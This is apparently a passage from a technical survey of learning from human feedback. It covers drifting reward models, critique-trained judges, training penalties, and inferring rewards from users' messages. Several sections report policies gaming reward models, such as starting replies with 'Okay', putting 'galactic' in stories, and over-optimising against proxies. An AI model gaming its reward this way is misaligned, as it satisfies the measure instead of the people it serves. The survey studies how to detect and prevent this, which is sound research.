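Even without a reward model, training on the policy's own histories has mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from checking the final result. A maths tutor trained on fixed histories reached 85.0% accuracy, and one trained in conversation with a role-playing simulator reached 89.3%. But on document editing, scored by overlap with the desired text, training with the simulator reached only 26.1, compared with 33.8 for fixed histories and 32.2 for the untrained model. Using a fine-tuned simulator raised the scores to 91.5% in maths and 34.6 in document editing. The method calls for real people's messages,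 but this simulator was trained on messages from a larger language model playing the user.

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each time a new batch of human preferences arrived, the team trained a new reward model on all the data collected so far. Some annotators compared replies to logged conversations, while others chatted with the character and compared its replies as they went. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on the newest batch it was trained on and on the next batch, which came about a month later.

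| Newest training data | Logged chats, same batch | Logged chats, next batch | Live chats, same batch | Live chats, next batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Every reward model did much worse on the next batch, and on live chats the first two were barely better than chance. Accuracy fell more on logged chats, where it started higher, so these results don't mean that reward models go out of date faster on live chats. The product and some of the questions for annotators were also changing, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop came from changes in the policy. Old data stayed useful, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The December reward model, trained on every batch, was as accurate on the September data as the September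 model had been.

A controlled test gives clearer evidence that conversation histories go out of date. Starting from the same model, the Meta team trained one version on histories from the latest chatbot and another on histories from earlier chatbots. Engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage with the chatbot, was 10.6% higher with the recent histories. In both versions the policy wrote only the last reply, so recent logs can be a less compute-intensive alternative to simulating whole conversations.

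Version 12 showed over-optimisation in public use. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and a reward model trained on internal chats scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, and treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

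Engagement is a poor measure of quality, because a chatbot can keep people talking without doing them any good. These results show that a reward model can become a poor predictor of what Meta wanted to increase, but they provide little evidence about whether the users were better off.

### Getting more from each expert judgement

People can't grade every reply in a training run, so the loop is practical only if a developer can learn a lot from a limited number of judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written criticism lets developers learn more from the same amount of expert feedback.

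A strong AI model stood in for the human expert in each of two tasks. In the first, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best initial experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plan. The grader wrote a detailed critique of each text, discussed what score it deserved and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

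During training, a weaker proxy judge supplied the reward. In each task, the proxy and the policy started as the same model, Qwen for the stories and Haiku for the research plans. Ye and Benton then used the expert's feedback to improve the proxy, either by changing its prompt or fine-tuning it.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (gain in expert score with the method) / (gain from training directly on expert scores)

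Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 gradings. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. A method that raised the story score by 31 points would therefore recover about 80% of that gain. The table gives the results and the reduction in expert gradings compared with direct training.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
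| --- | --- | --- |
| It didn't (plain grading prompt) | 8% | 39% |
| Updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the prompt updates, the expert model compared ten of its own gradings with the proxy's and wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's grading closer to its own. The researchers generated several rubrics, kept the three that produced gradings closest to the expert's, and trained until the expert's score fell. Then they collected new gradings and generated new rubrics. For stories, nearly all the improvement came before the second set of rubrics. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain prompt, so the 35% there isn't evidence that the feedback helped. The researchers used most of the expert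 gradings to check for over-optimisation and choose between prompts.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole written grading, then trained it again every few hundred steps on gradings of the policy's latest texts. With less data, the story runs became unstable in later rounds, which is the main reason they stopped at about 80%.

The clearest evidence for fresh feedback comes from a further test with the stories, in which Ye and Benton used proxies from different rounds, without further updates, to each train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the original model's stories, did not. The later proxies had also trained on more data, which could explain some of the difference. But all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on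 stories like the original model's, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps, when the policy's stories had changed.

The written part of the grading also seems to matter. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps in every round, much sooner than with the proxy trained on full gradings. Each update made the score-only proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy soon learned to exploit new weaknesses.

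The two proxies also differed in how they produced scores, which complicates the comparison. The proxy trained on full gradings wrote a critique before giving a score, while the score-only proxy gave a score directly. Writing a critique first may have made the first proxy harder to exploit, regardless of what it learned from the expert's critiques. A third proxy partly addresses this problem. It was trained on the expert's critiques but not the expert's scores, and still recovered about 80% of the gap. Full gradings gave the same result with the same amount of data, so a human expert might not need to give scores.

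Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict over-optimisation. For each prompt, they measured how closely the proxy and the expert agreed about which texts were better than average. Proxies that agreed more with the expert usually worked better. But the expert's score sometimes fell while the agreement was still positive, and measuring the agreement precisely took about 1,000 gradings. Developers still have to check the policy's output directly to know when to stop training.

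The same AI expert, Opus, gave the feedback and measured the results, so recovering 100% of the gap means satisfying Opus, and human experts may have different tastes. The study covers two tasks, writing a story and writing a research plan, with only one or two runs of each method. Both tasks end after a single reply, so the policy never has to continue from something it wrote earlier. The results support using online written feedback to keep a judge up to date, but the study doesn't test multi-turn learning.

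### Adding penalties during training

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct its mistakes as they appear. Baldo and colleagues' counselling model learned to begin most of its replies with "Okay", and they developed a method called Dynalize to correct such mistakes.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, since those are the ones that training reinforces. If it finds a habit in replies to at least two prompts, it writes a description that becomes a new penalty, unless an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

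reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that the reply triggers)

For example, a reply that scores 1.4 but shows two bad habits gets a reward of 0.4, which is less than the 0.9 for a plain reply. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled replies trigger it. In counselling, the language model found 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked.

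Baldo and colleagues first tested this on single replies. The counselling policy's benchmark score peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37 with the reward model alone, compared with a peak of 3.92 and a final score of 3.80 with penalties. On a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100, the policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties, and almost all its stories ended up containing the word "galactic". With penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The higher peaks suggest that the penalties did more than postpone the decline. All these scores come from AI judges, though three judges agreed about the counselling results.

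Multi-turn training alone did not prevent reward hacking. In the run with a simulated patient, the policy still over-optimised without penalties, while the benchmark score stayed high with them. One likely reason is that the reward was the average of the scores for the individual replies. If a habit adds 0.2 to the score of every reply, it also adds 0.2 to the average, so training encourages the habit as much as single-reply training does. The history given to the reward model included the repetition, but that helps only if the model gives repetitive replies lower scores.

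The penalties also miss patterns across replies. In the multi-turn run, each penalty counted only once per conversation, so a policy that had shown a habit once lost nothing more by repeating it. The instructions also called for flaws that a judge could recognise in a single reply. This works better for stacked questions than for problems that develop over a conversation, such as advice that gradually contradicts itself.

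Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new pairs, each with one high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and one reply that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on it still over-optimised, mostly through different habits.

This was a single update, and the new labels came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores, not from psychologists. That makes it a much weaker test of the loop than the experiments by Wolf and colleagues or by Ye and Benton, which collected new judgements in every round. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, and a developer could not have told from those figures alone that the policy could exploit either model.

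## What can a written reply teach that a comparison cannot?

A choice between two replies, like a thumbs up or down, carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and usually less. If a reward model already gives the reply that lists causes an 82% chance of beating the reply that asks about the dough, a labeller's pick carries 0.68 bits on average. In a written reply, a person can say what is wrong, where it is and how to fix it.

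Suppose the fifth of the assistant's eight tips is to bake at 180 °C, and the baker writes back, "The fifth tip is wrong, sourdough needs 230 degrees." If any of the tips could have been wrong and there are 16 plausible temperatures, the message singles out one of 8 × 16 = 128 possible corrections, which takes seven bits. A labeller who never made mistakes would need seven comparisons to convey as much, even if someone designed each pair for the purpose:

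| Comparison | The labeller picks | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tips 1–4 or tips 5–8 | Tips 1–4 | The mistake is in tips 5–8 |
| Tips 5–6 or tips 7–8 | Tips 7–8 | It is in tip 5 or 6 |
| Tip 5 or tip 6 | Tip 6 | It is in tip 5 |
| 180 °C or 190 °C | 190 °C | 190 to 260 °C |
| 220 °C or 230 °C | 230 °C | 230 to 260 °C |
| 240 °C or 250 °C | 240 °C | 230 or 240 °C |
| 230 °C or 240 °C | 230 °C | 230 °C |

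If the labeller were wrong 18% of the time, each pick would carry at most 0.32 bits of information, so the same correction would take at least 22 comparisons. It would take far more with ordinary preference data, where the two replies differ in many ways at once.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes language as rich but often too vague to determine what a person wants, so it combines written reasons with ordinary comparisons.

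### What an even vote can hide

Counting the bits in a label can overstate what it reveals about quality. Suppose labellers are split evenly between two diagnoses of the flat loaf. The diagnoses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few labellers had the time or knowledge to spot. A Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies nearly equal scores either way.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding attention to the formula:

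P(y preferred to y′) = σ(η + aΔ)

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a careful labeller would find, a measures how well labellers notice it, and η is any bias, such as a taste for longer replies. If a and η are both zero, the vote is a coin toss, which has a full bit of entropy but no information about quality. When a is small, the number of labels needed to find the better reply grows with 1/(aΔ)². Without bias, finding the better reply 95% of the time takes at least 4 labels if aΔ is 1, and at least 325 if a is a tenth as large.

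Uneven attention can make a Bradley-Terry model score the wrong reply highest. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three replies and C the worst. About 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but with 100 votes on each, B wins 128 times and A only 120, so the model gives B the highest score.

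Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous replies. Circular preferences made up 4.2% of the variation, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically clear, but ignoring it worsens a model's predictions by only about 0.001 bits per vote. It may also come from pooling different people and different requests, so it's weak evidence that limited attention matters much in practice.

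### How much faster can a model learn?

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner searching for a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the number of attempts that can each still reveal something new about which answers are right. The last column omits constant factors.

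| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | 10 options, 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | A constant | 1 |

The figure of 100,000 applies to all-or-nothing rewards, and comparisons can do much better. If a labeller always prefers the solution with more correct steps, nine comparisons are enough to find the best of ten options for one step, and 45 are enough for all five steps. Comparisons are then about as efficient as being told where the first mistake is, but someone has to construct pairs that differ in only one step.

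The analysis assumes that the learner can tell which explanations a comment rules out, and that the comments aren't systematically misleading. It also treats each attempt as separate, so it doesn't cover conversations in which one reply changes the next.

### Do the words help to predict which reply people prefer?

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey posted in August 2026, gives reason to temper enthusiasm for written feedback. It analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compare two replies, grade the difference and explain their choice. The analysis measures how well one annotator's feedback predicts the majority's choice. The annotator's own choice supplied most of the information, and the grade and the explanation each added only a little.

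This is less surprising than it sounds, because each annotator's choice is one of the votes that make up the majority. The analysis may also have missed much of the explanations' meaning, because it reduced each one to 384 numbers and gave them to a simple classifier. Still, a developer who only wants to know which of two replies people prefer should probably pay for more choices before paying for explanations.

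The explanations were more useful for inferring how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen reply. They carried about 0.89 bits of information about this strength, compared with roughly zero after shuffling. But a developer can ask annotators for it directly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded comparisons, and the models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

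Comments also gave some indication of what to change. The difference in meaning between the comments on two replies aligned slightly with the difference between the replies themselves, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, compared with zero after shuffling. The survey also claims that language explains why annotators disagree, but its test of disagreement used only the text of the replies.

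If this analysis is right, written feedback should help only modestly with picking the preferred reply, and more with diagnosing or repairing a fault.

### Training a judge on human critiques

Developers often train critique-writing judges by rewarding them for picking the correct reply, but a judge choosing between two replies can be right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the critiques that accompanied correct picks with human critiques of the same replies. They counted the critique as flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small open judge's.

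In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution but gave better structure as the reason and described both as factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may name a real fault that the human left out, so the percentages are probably a little high.

Wang and colleagues then added the critique to the judge's reward:

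- 0 for a wrong pick
- 1 for a correct pick with a poor critique
- 1 + λ for a correct pick with a critique that matches the human one

A language model extracts the main arguments from the human's and the judge's critiques and calculates an F1 score for their overlap. The critiques count as matching if the score is above 0.5. If the human makes two arguments and the judge makes three, and they share one, the score is 0.4 and the judge gets no bonus. If they share two, the score is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus.

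Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict this reward on other data. A fixed version of that model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, just as a fixed reward model does when a chatbot changes. Updating it alongside the judge kept it accurate and produced a better judge.

A seven-billion-parameter judge trained with critiques was only slightly better at picking the preferred reply than one trained without them, averaging 63.4% compared with 61.6% across seven benchmarks. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The gain was larger when the team used each judge to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four AI judges, and its replies were shorter.

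The critiques were also more useful for repairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to revise a small model's programs, 87.2% passed the tests, compared with 82.3% when it used the other judge's critiques. Both results fit the survey's distinction between choosing a reply and improving one, as well as Ye and Benton's finding that a judge trained on an expert's critiques can do well without the expert's scores.

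### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

A developer can also turn comments into labels that a simpler reward model can use. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model break down HelpSteer3's comments into principles that a reply either meets or fails. For instance, a comment asking for an explanation beside a corrected line of code becomes "includes inline comments: no".

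They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same reply had made a similar point. This cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126 principles, and a majority agreed with 89% of them.

The reward model takes the conversation, the reply and one principle as input, and predicts whether the reply satisfies the principle. Its score is log P(yes) − log P(no), so a 90% chance of "yes" gives 2.2. The model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and replies scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Both tests mainly reward correct answers.

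For these tests, however, the researchers chose a suitable principle for each type of question, and a Bradley-Terry model can't use that information. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Most of the advantage on JudgeBench therefore came from giving the reward model a principle suited to the question. This helps a developer who knows which quality matters, but it isn't evidence that comments teach much more than comparisons about overall preference.

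The NVIDIA team also used a generative version of the reward model to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Qwen3's score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6. The paper reports no matching run with a Bradley-Terry reward, so the improvement can't be credited to the comments alone.

The conversion keeps the fault but loses most of the detail about where it is and how to fix it. The baker's message would become something like "accurate baking temperature: no", without the 230 degrees. Requiring annotators to agree also removes individual tastes, which makes sense for a general judge but not for a personal assistant.

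### Giving the comment to the policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, keep the whole comment and do without a reward. They point out that a correct but repetitive reply and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8, although they need different changes. Their method places the comment c before the request x and trains the policy to produce the reply y that received it. With enough data, the policy learns

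π(y | x, c) proportional to π₀(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

When people use the model, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of their request. Suppose the original model asks about the dough half the time and gives the list half the time. If 60% of bakers praise the question and 20% praise the list, the model conditioned on praise will ask 75% of the time. Ordinary training would reach the same policy with log P(c | x, y) as the reward and β = 1. With conditioning, the developer never has to calculate that reward, and critical comments are useful too, because they teach the model which replies to associate with criticism.

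In a second, online stage, the model writes replies conditioned on praise, receives new comments on them and trains on the results. Luo and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using comments and scores from GPT-5 nano. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. Standard reinforcement learning on the scores reached 38.4%, so the extra information in the comments made little difference to accuracy. This may be partly because many of the comments were general remarks about correctness and clarity.

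The comments gave more control. On 500 maths problems, the model answered 68.5% correctly when conditioned on a very positive comment and 17.1% when conditioned on a very negative one. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 23% for the positive comment.

Casual comments in the style of ordinary users also worked. In a comparison that used a less effective training setup, they gave 32.8% accuracy, against 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Learning from written comments can still lead a model to take one preference too far. Short answers drew praise for being concise, and training on that praise made answers even shorter until the researchers removed comments about length.

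### Using feedback to improve the first attempt

A model that can correct its answer after criticism may still make the same mistake next time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to improve the first answer, because users often want a good reply without first having to criticise a bad one. During training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answers, receives a written critique from a much larger Qwen model, and answers again.

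The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give its improved second answer in response to the original request. Each second answer gets credit for how far its score exceeds the first answers' average. If 25% of first answers and all second answers are correct, comparing the second answers with one another gives no signal, while comparing them with the first answers gives each a credit of 0.75.

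The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, so it learns what a critic would notice without having to copy a corrected answer. The table shows the quality of first answers, as percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and a score out of 10 for story writing.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
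| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Maths problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In these tasks, just including critiques in a two-attempt conversation didn't improve the first answer, but in another puzzle it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

When Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence that indicated only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked much less well. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that a model can learn more from a written critique than from a right-or-wrong label. But the critic was a far larger model than the learner, so part of the benefit may have come from the critic's knowledge.

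The puzzles and maths problems contain everything a model needs to answer them, but a user's correction often adds new information. Suppose a baker asks for a recipe, gets it in cups and writes back, "I use grams." Training the model to give the corrected recipe in its first reply teaches it to guess grams, although the next baker may prefer cups. It might have been better to ask about units first, but neither method is designed to find that reply.

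### Learning from users' follow-up messages

The other methods mostly used comments from paid annotators or AI models, but people already give chatbots a lot of written feedback in ordinary use. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages asked for another attempt and included clarification or feedback, while just over 1% expressed praise. After the fifth exchange, the share with feedback rose to 83%.

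Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) has two versions. In both, a language model first summarises a user's past conversations into a persona, such as someone who likes statistics and formal answers.

In the first version, user-guided rewrites, the model revises a reply using the user's follow-up. It then trains with DPO to prefer the rewrite over the original, conditioned on the persona and the conversation so far. Including the persona partly solves the problem with grams and cups, because the model can learn to use grams for people who have asked for them before. It doesn't help when the follow-up contains a new fact, such as the type of oven.

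The second version, user-based rewards, also covers requests that had no follow-up. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a preference pair.

Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared the Llama model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The figures are win rates in per cent, and the model was given no persona during the test.

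| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows the request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Rewards that use the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement came without the users' feedback or personas. Follow-ups added 5.7 points overall, while personas added 3.4 points overall and 8.3 on how well replies fit the user. Supplying a persona during the test raised the overall win rate for guided rewrites further, to 54.9%. Ten people who compared the trained models with the original Llama model preferred the trained ones 73% to 74% of the time.

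Personas made little difference on standard benchmarks, which have no particular user. On AlpacaEval, the two kinds of reward gave win rates of 77.9% and 77.0% after correcting for length. So the evidence supports learning from users mainly for personalisation and for following real requests.

Another experiment tested feedback that shows where a mistake is but not how to fix it. Simulated users pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 incorrect maths solutions, and the model revised them. Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment had no control in which the model revised the solutions without knowing where the mistake was, so it is unclear how much this information helped.

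RLHI still relies on an ordinary reward model to filter feedback. It discards rewrites that the reward model scores below the original, and also filters out low-quality data. Guided rewrites improved the overall win rate by about 23 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. If the reward model undervalues clarifying questions, the filter will tend to remove rewrites that contain them, even when the user wanted one.

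The preferences also still apply to single replies. The method uses the next user message to improve the reply before it, but it never continues the conversation from the rewritten reply to see whether the conversation goes better. The test also compares each new reply with the original without a further response from the user.

The users also weren't responding to the model being trained. They wrote their follow-ups to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with reconstructions by Llama, so a user's complaint may not quite fit the reply it is paired with. The second version generates new replies during training, but the requests and personas come from the same fixed data. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test this.

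## What would inverse reinforcement learning from written feedback involve?

When a user writes "Shorter, please", a developer can use the message to improve one reply. The message is also evidence of what the user wants in general, which could help with replies the user never comments on. Inverse reinforcement learning draws such conclusions by looking for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Researchers have built several parts of a system that would infer rewards from users' words, but apparently not the whole system.

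### From behaviour to a hidden reward

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the baker sees three replies to each question and always picks the shortest. The baker may value brevity, or may dislike lists, if the shortest reply never contained one. A reward that gives every reply the same score also fits, because no choice would then be a mistake.

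Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, rules out the last explanation. It assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't, with

P(choice) proportional to exp(r(choice))

This model has the highest entropy of all those that match certain averages in the data, such as the average length of the chosen replies, so it assumes as little as possible about everything else. If all the scores were equal, the baker would pick each of the three replies a third of the time. If the baker actually picks the shortest 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the shortest must score about 2.9 higher than each of the others, since log(0.90 / 0.05) is 2.9. The method still can't tell whether the baker likes short replies or dislikes lists if the shorter replies in the data are always the ones without lists.

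Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2007, keeps all the explanations and gives each a probability. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before any behaviour is observed, and raises the probability of rewards that predict the behaviour well. If a preference for brevity and a dislike of lists predict the same choices, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior until the baker chooses between, say, a short list and a long paragraph.

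Ordinary preference learning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. The behaviour is a labeller's choice between two replies, which reduces the maximum-entropy formula to the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and van der Schaar therefore count both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning in their 2025 review. The constant f(x), which comparisons can't reveal, is one form of the general ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Inferring a reward from what users write would therefore widen the evidence developers already use, without requiring a new theory of what a reward is.

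### Rewards from demonstrations

The classic evidence in inverse reinforcement learning is a demonstration, such as a recording of an expert driver. For a language model, a demonstration is a good reply written by a person or a stronger model. Developers normally train the model to imitate such replies directly, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Sun (2024) shows in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to minimising one version of the KL divergence between the demonstrator's replies and the model's. That version trains the model to cover everything the demonstrator might write, which suits tasks with a narrow range of good answers better than open-ended ones.

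The alternative is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and then look for replies that score highly. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, train a classifier to tell good replies from the model's own. If D is the probability that a reply came from the better source, the reward is

r(x, y) = log D − log(1 − D)

A reply with D = 0.88 gets a reward of about 2. The reward is the raw score of a pointwise classifier whose labels record where each reply came from, so nobody has to judge the replies.

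Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then used its new replies as the good examples and the original model's replies as the bad ones. GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, and the models in training were the much weaker GPT-2 and a two-billion-parameter Gemma. If the demonstrations themselves had been the good examples, a classifier could have identified them by GPT-4's typical verbs or formatting and learned little about quality. The replies from before and after fine-tuning came from nearly the same model, so they differed mainly in what the fine-tuning had improved.

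The resulting reward model picked the best of several replies, and GPT-4 compared its picks with those of a reward model trained on human preferences. The demonstration-based model won 42% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 23%. On helpfulness, it won 32% and lost 38%. The results suggest that a developer can learn a useful reward without preference comparisons, though GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so its own style may have had an advantage.

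Cai and colleagues use the Bayesian approach and learn a distribution over rewards. Their model predicts a mean and standard deviation for the reward at every token, and can learn from demonstrations or comparisons. During training, they also require each reward to match the drop in value from one token to the next, which keeps the reward consistent with the policy. They report better results than Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO. They reward parts of a reply partly because people can say which parts influenced their judgement, but their method doesn't use such explanations. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also learns from example comparisons, and represents uncertainty about which of two replies someone would prefer.

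All these methods work with finished replies. In a conversation, the user rarely shows what the assistant should have written, so the evidence has to come from the user's messages.

### Inferring a reward from messages

A version for written feedback needs three parts:

1. A prior P(θ) over the rewards that a user might have, where θ stands for one possible reward.
2. A user model P(o | x, y, θ), which gives the probability that a user with reward θ would write the message o after history x and reply y.
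3. An update after each message, which multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability it gave to that message, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the baker may want either brevity or detail, and the assistant begins with a probability of 0.5 for each. It sends the list of eight causes, and the baker writes "Shorter, please". A user who wants brevity would write this 40% of the time after such a list, and a user who wants detail 5% of the time. The probability of brevity becomes

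0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

The assistant sends three short points, and the baker writes "Expand point 2".

| Message | Likelihood if the user wants brevity | Likelihood if the user wants detail | Probability of brevity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| "Shorter, please" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| "Expand point 2" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The second message weakens the first conclusion but doesn't reverse it. An assistant that restarted from 0.5 and considered only "Expand point 2" would put the probability of brevity at 0.2.

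This can change what the assistant should do. After expanding point 2, it has to decide how to answer the baker's next question. Suppose a short reply is worth 1 to a user who wants brevity and 0.2 to one who wants detail, while a long reply is worth 0.4 to the first user and 1 to the second.

| Evidence used | Probability of brevity | Expected value of a short reply | Expected value of a long reply |
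| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both messages | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Only the last message | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

With both messages the short reply is better, and with only the last one the long reply is.

The answer also depends on which rewards the prior includes. The baker may want short answers by default and depth on request, which would explain both messages. If this third possibility has the same prior as the others and a likelihood of 0.4 for each message, its probability after the second message is 0.73, against 0.18 for brevity and 0.09 for detail. If the developer leaves it out of the prior because they never thought of it, the method cannot infer it, however long the conversation runs.

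An assistant can use these probabilities immediately, as in the example, or a developer can train the policy on the average reward they imply. Either way, inverse reinforcement learning would supply only the standard for judging a conversation. The developer would still need a method such as REFUEL to work out the value of each reply.

### Two experiments with hidden preferences

Researchers tested the idea on small problems before modern chatbots existed. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired people as teacher and learner in a game where the learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each kind of shape was worth. After each round, the teacher sent the learner whatever feedback they liked.

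The messages from 104 pairs took three forms. Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds, described the shapes' values in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They mostly began with descriptions and moved to praise as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues turned each message into a sentiment score and a set of features that it referred to. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16 and referred to yellow shapes. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and referred to whatever the robot had just collected. They then assumed that

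sentiment = total hidden value of those features + random noise

and updated a probability distribution over the hidden values after each message, as in the baker example.

The study compared a small neural network and two versions of this learner in live games with 148 new participants. The literal version took messages at face value. The pragmatic version also assumed that naming something without comment, as in "pink circles", is a recommendation, and that features nobody mentions are probably not worth collecting. The scores are average percentages of the best possible result.

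| Learner | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

With the two assumptions, the model did almost as well as human learners, who also had the advantage of seeing their score. This suggests that people communicate a good deal through what they leave out, and that a learner can recover that information only with a reasonable model of how they write.

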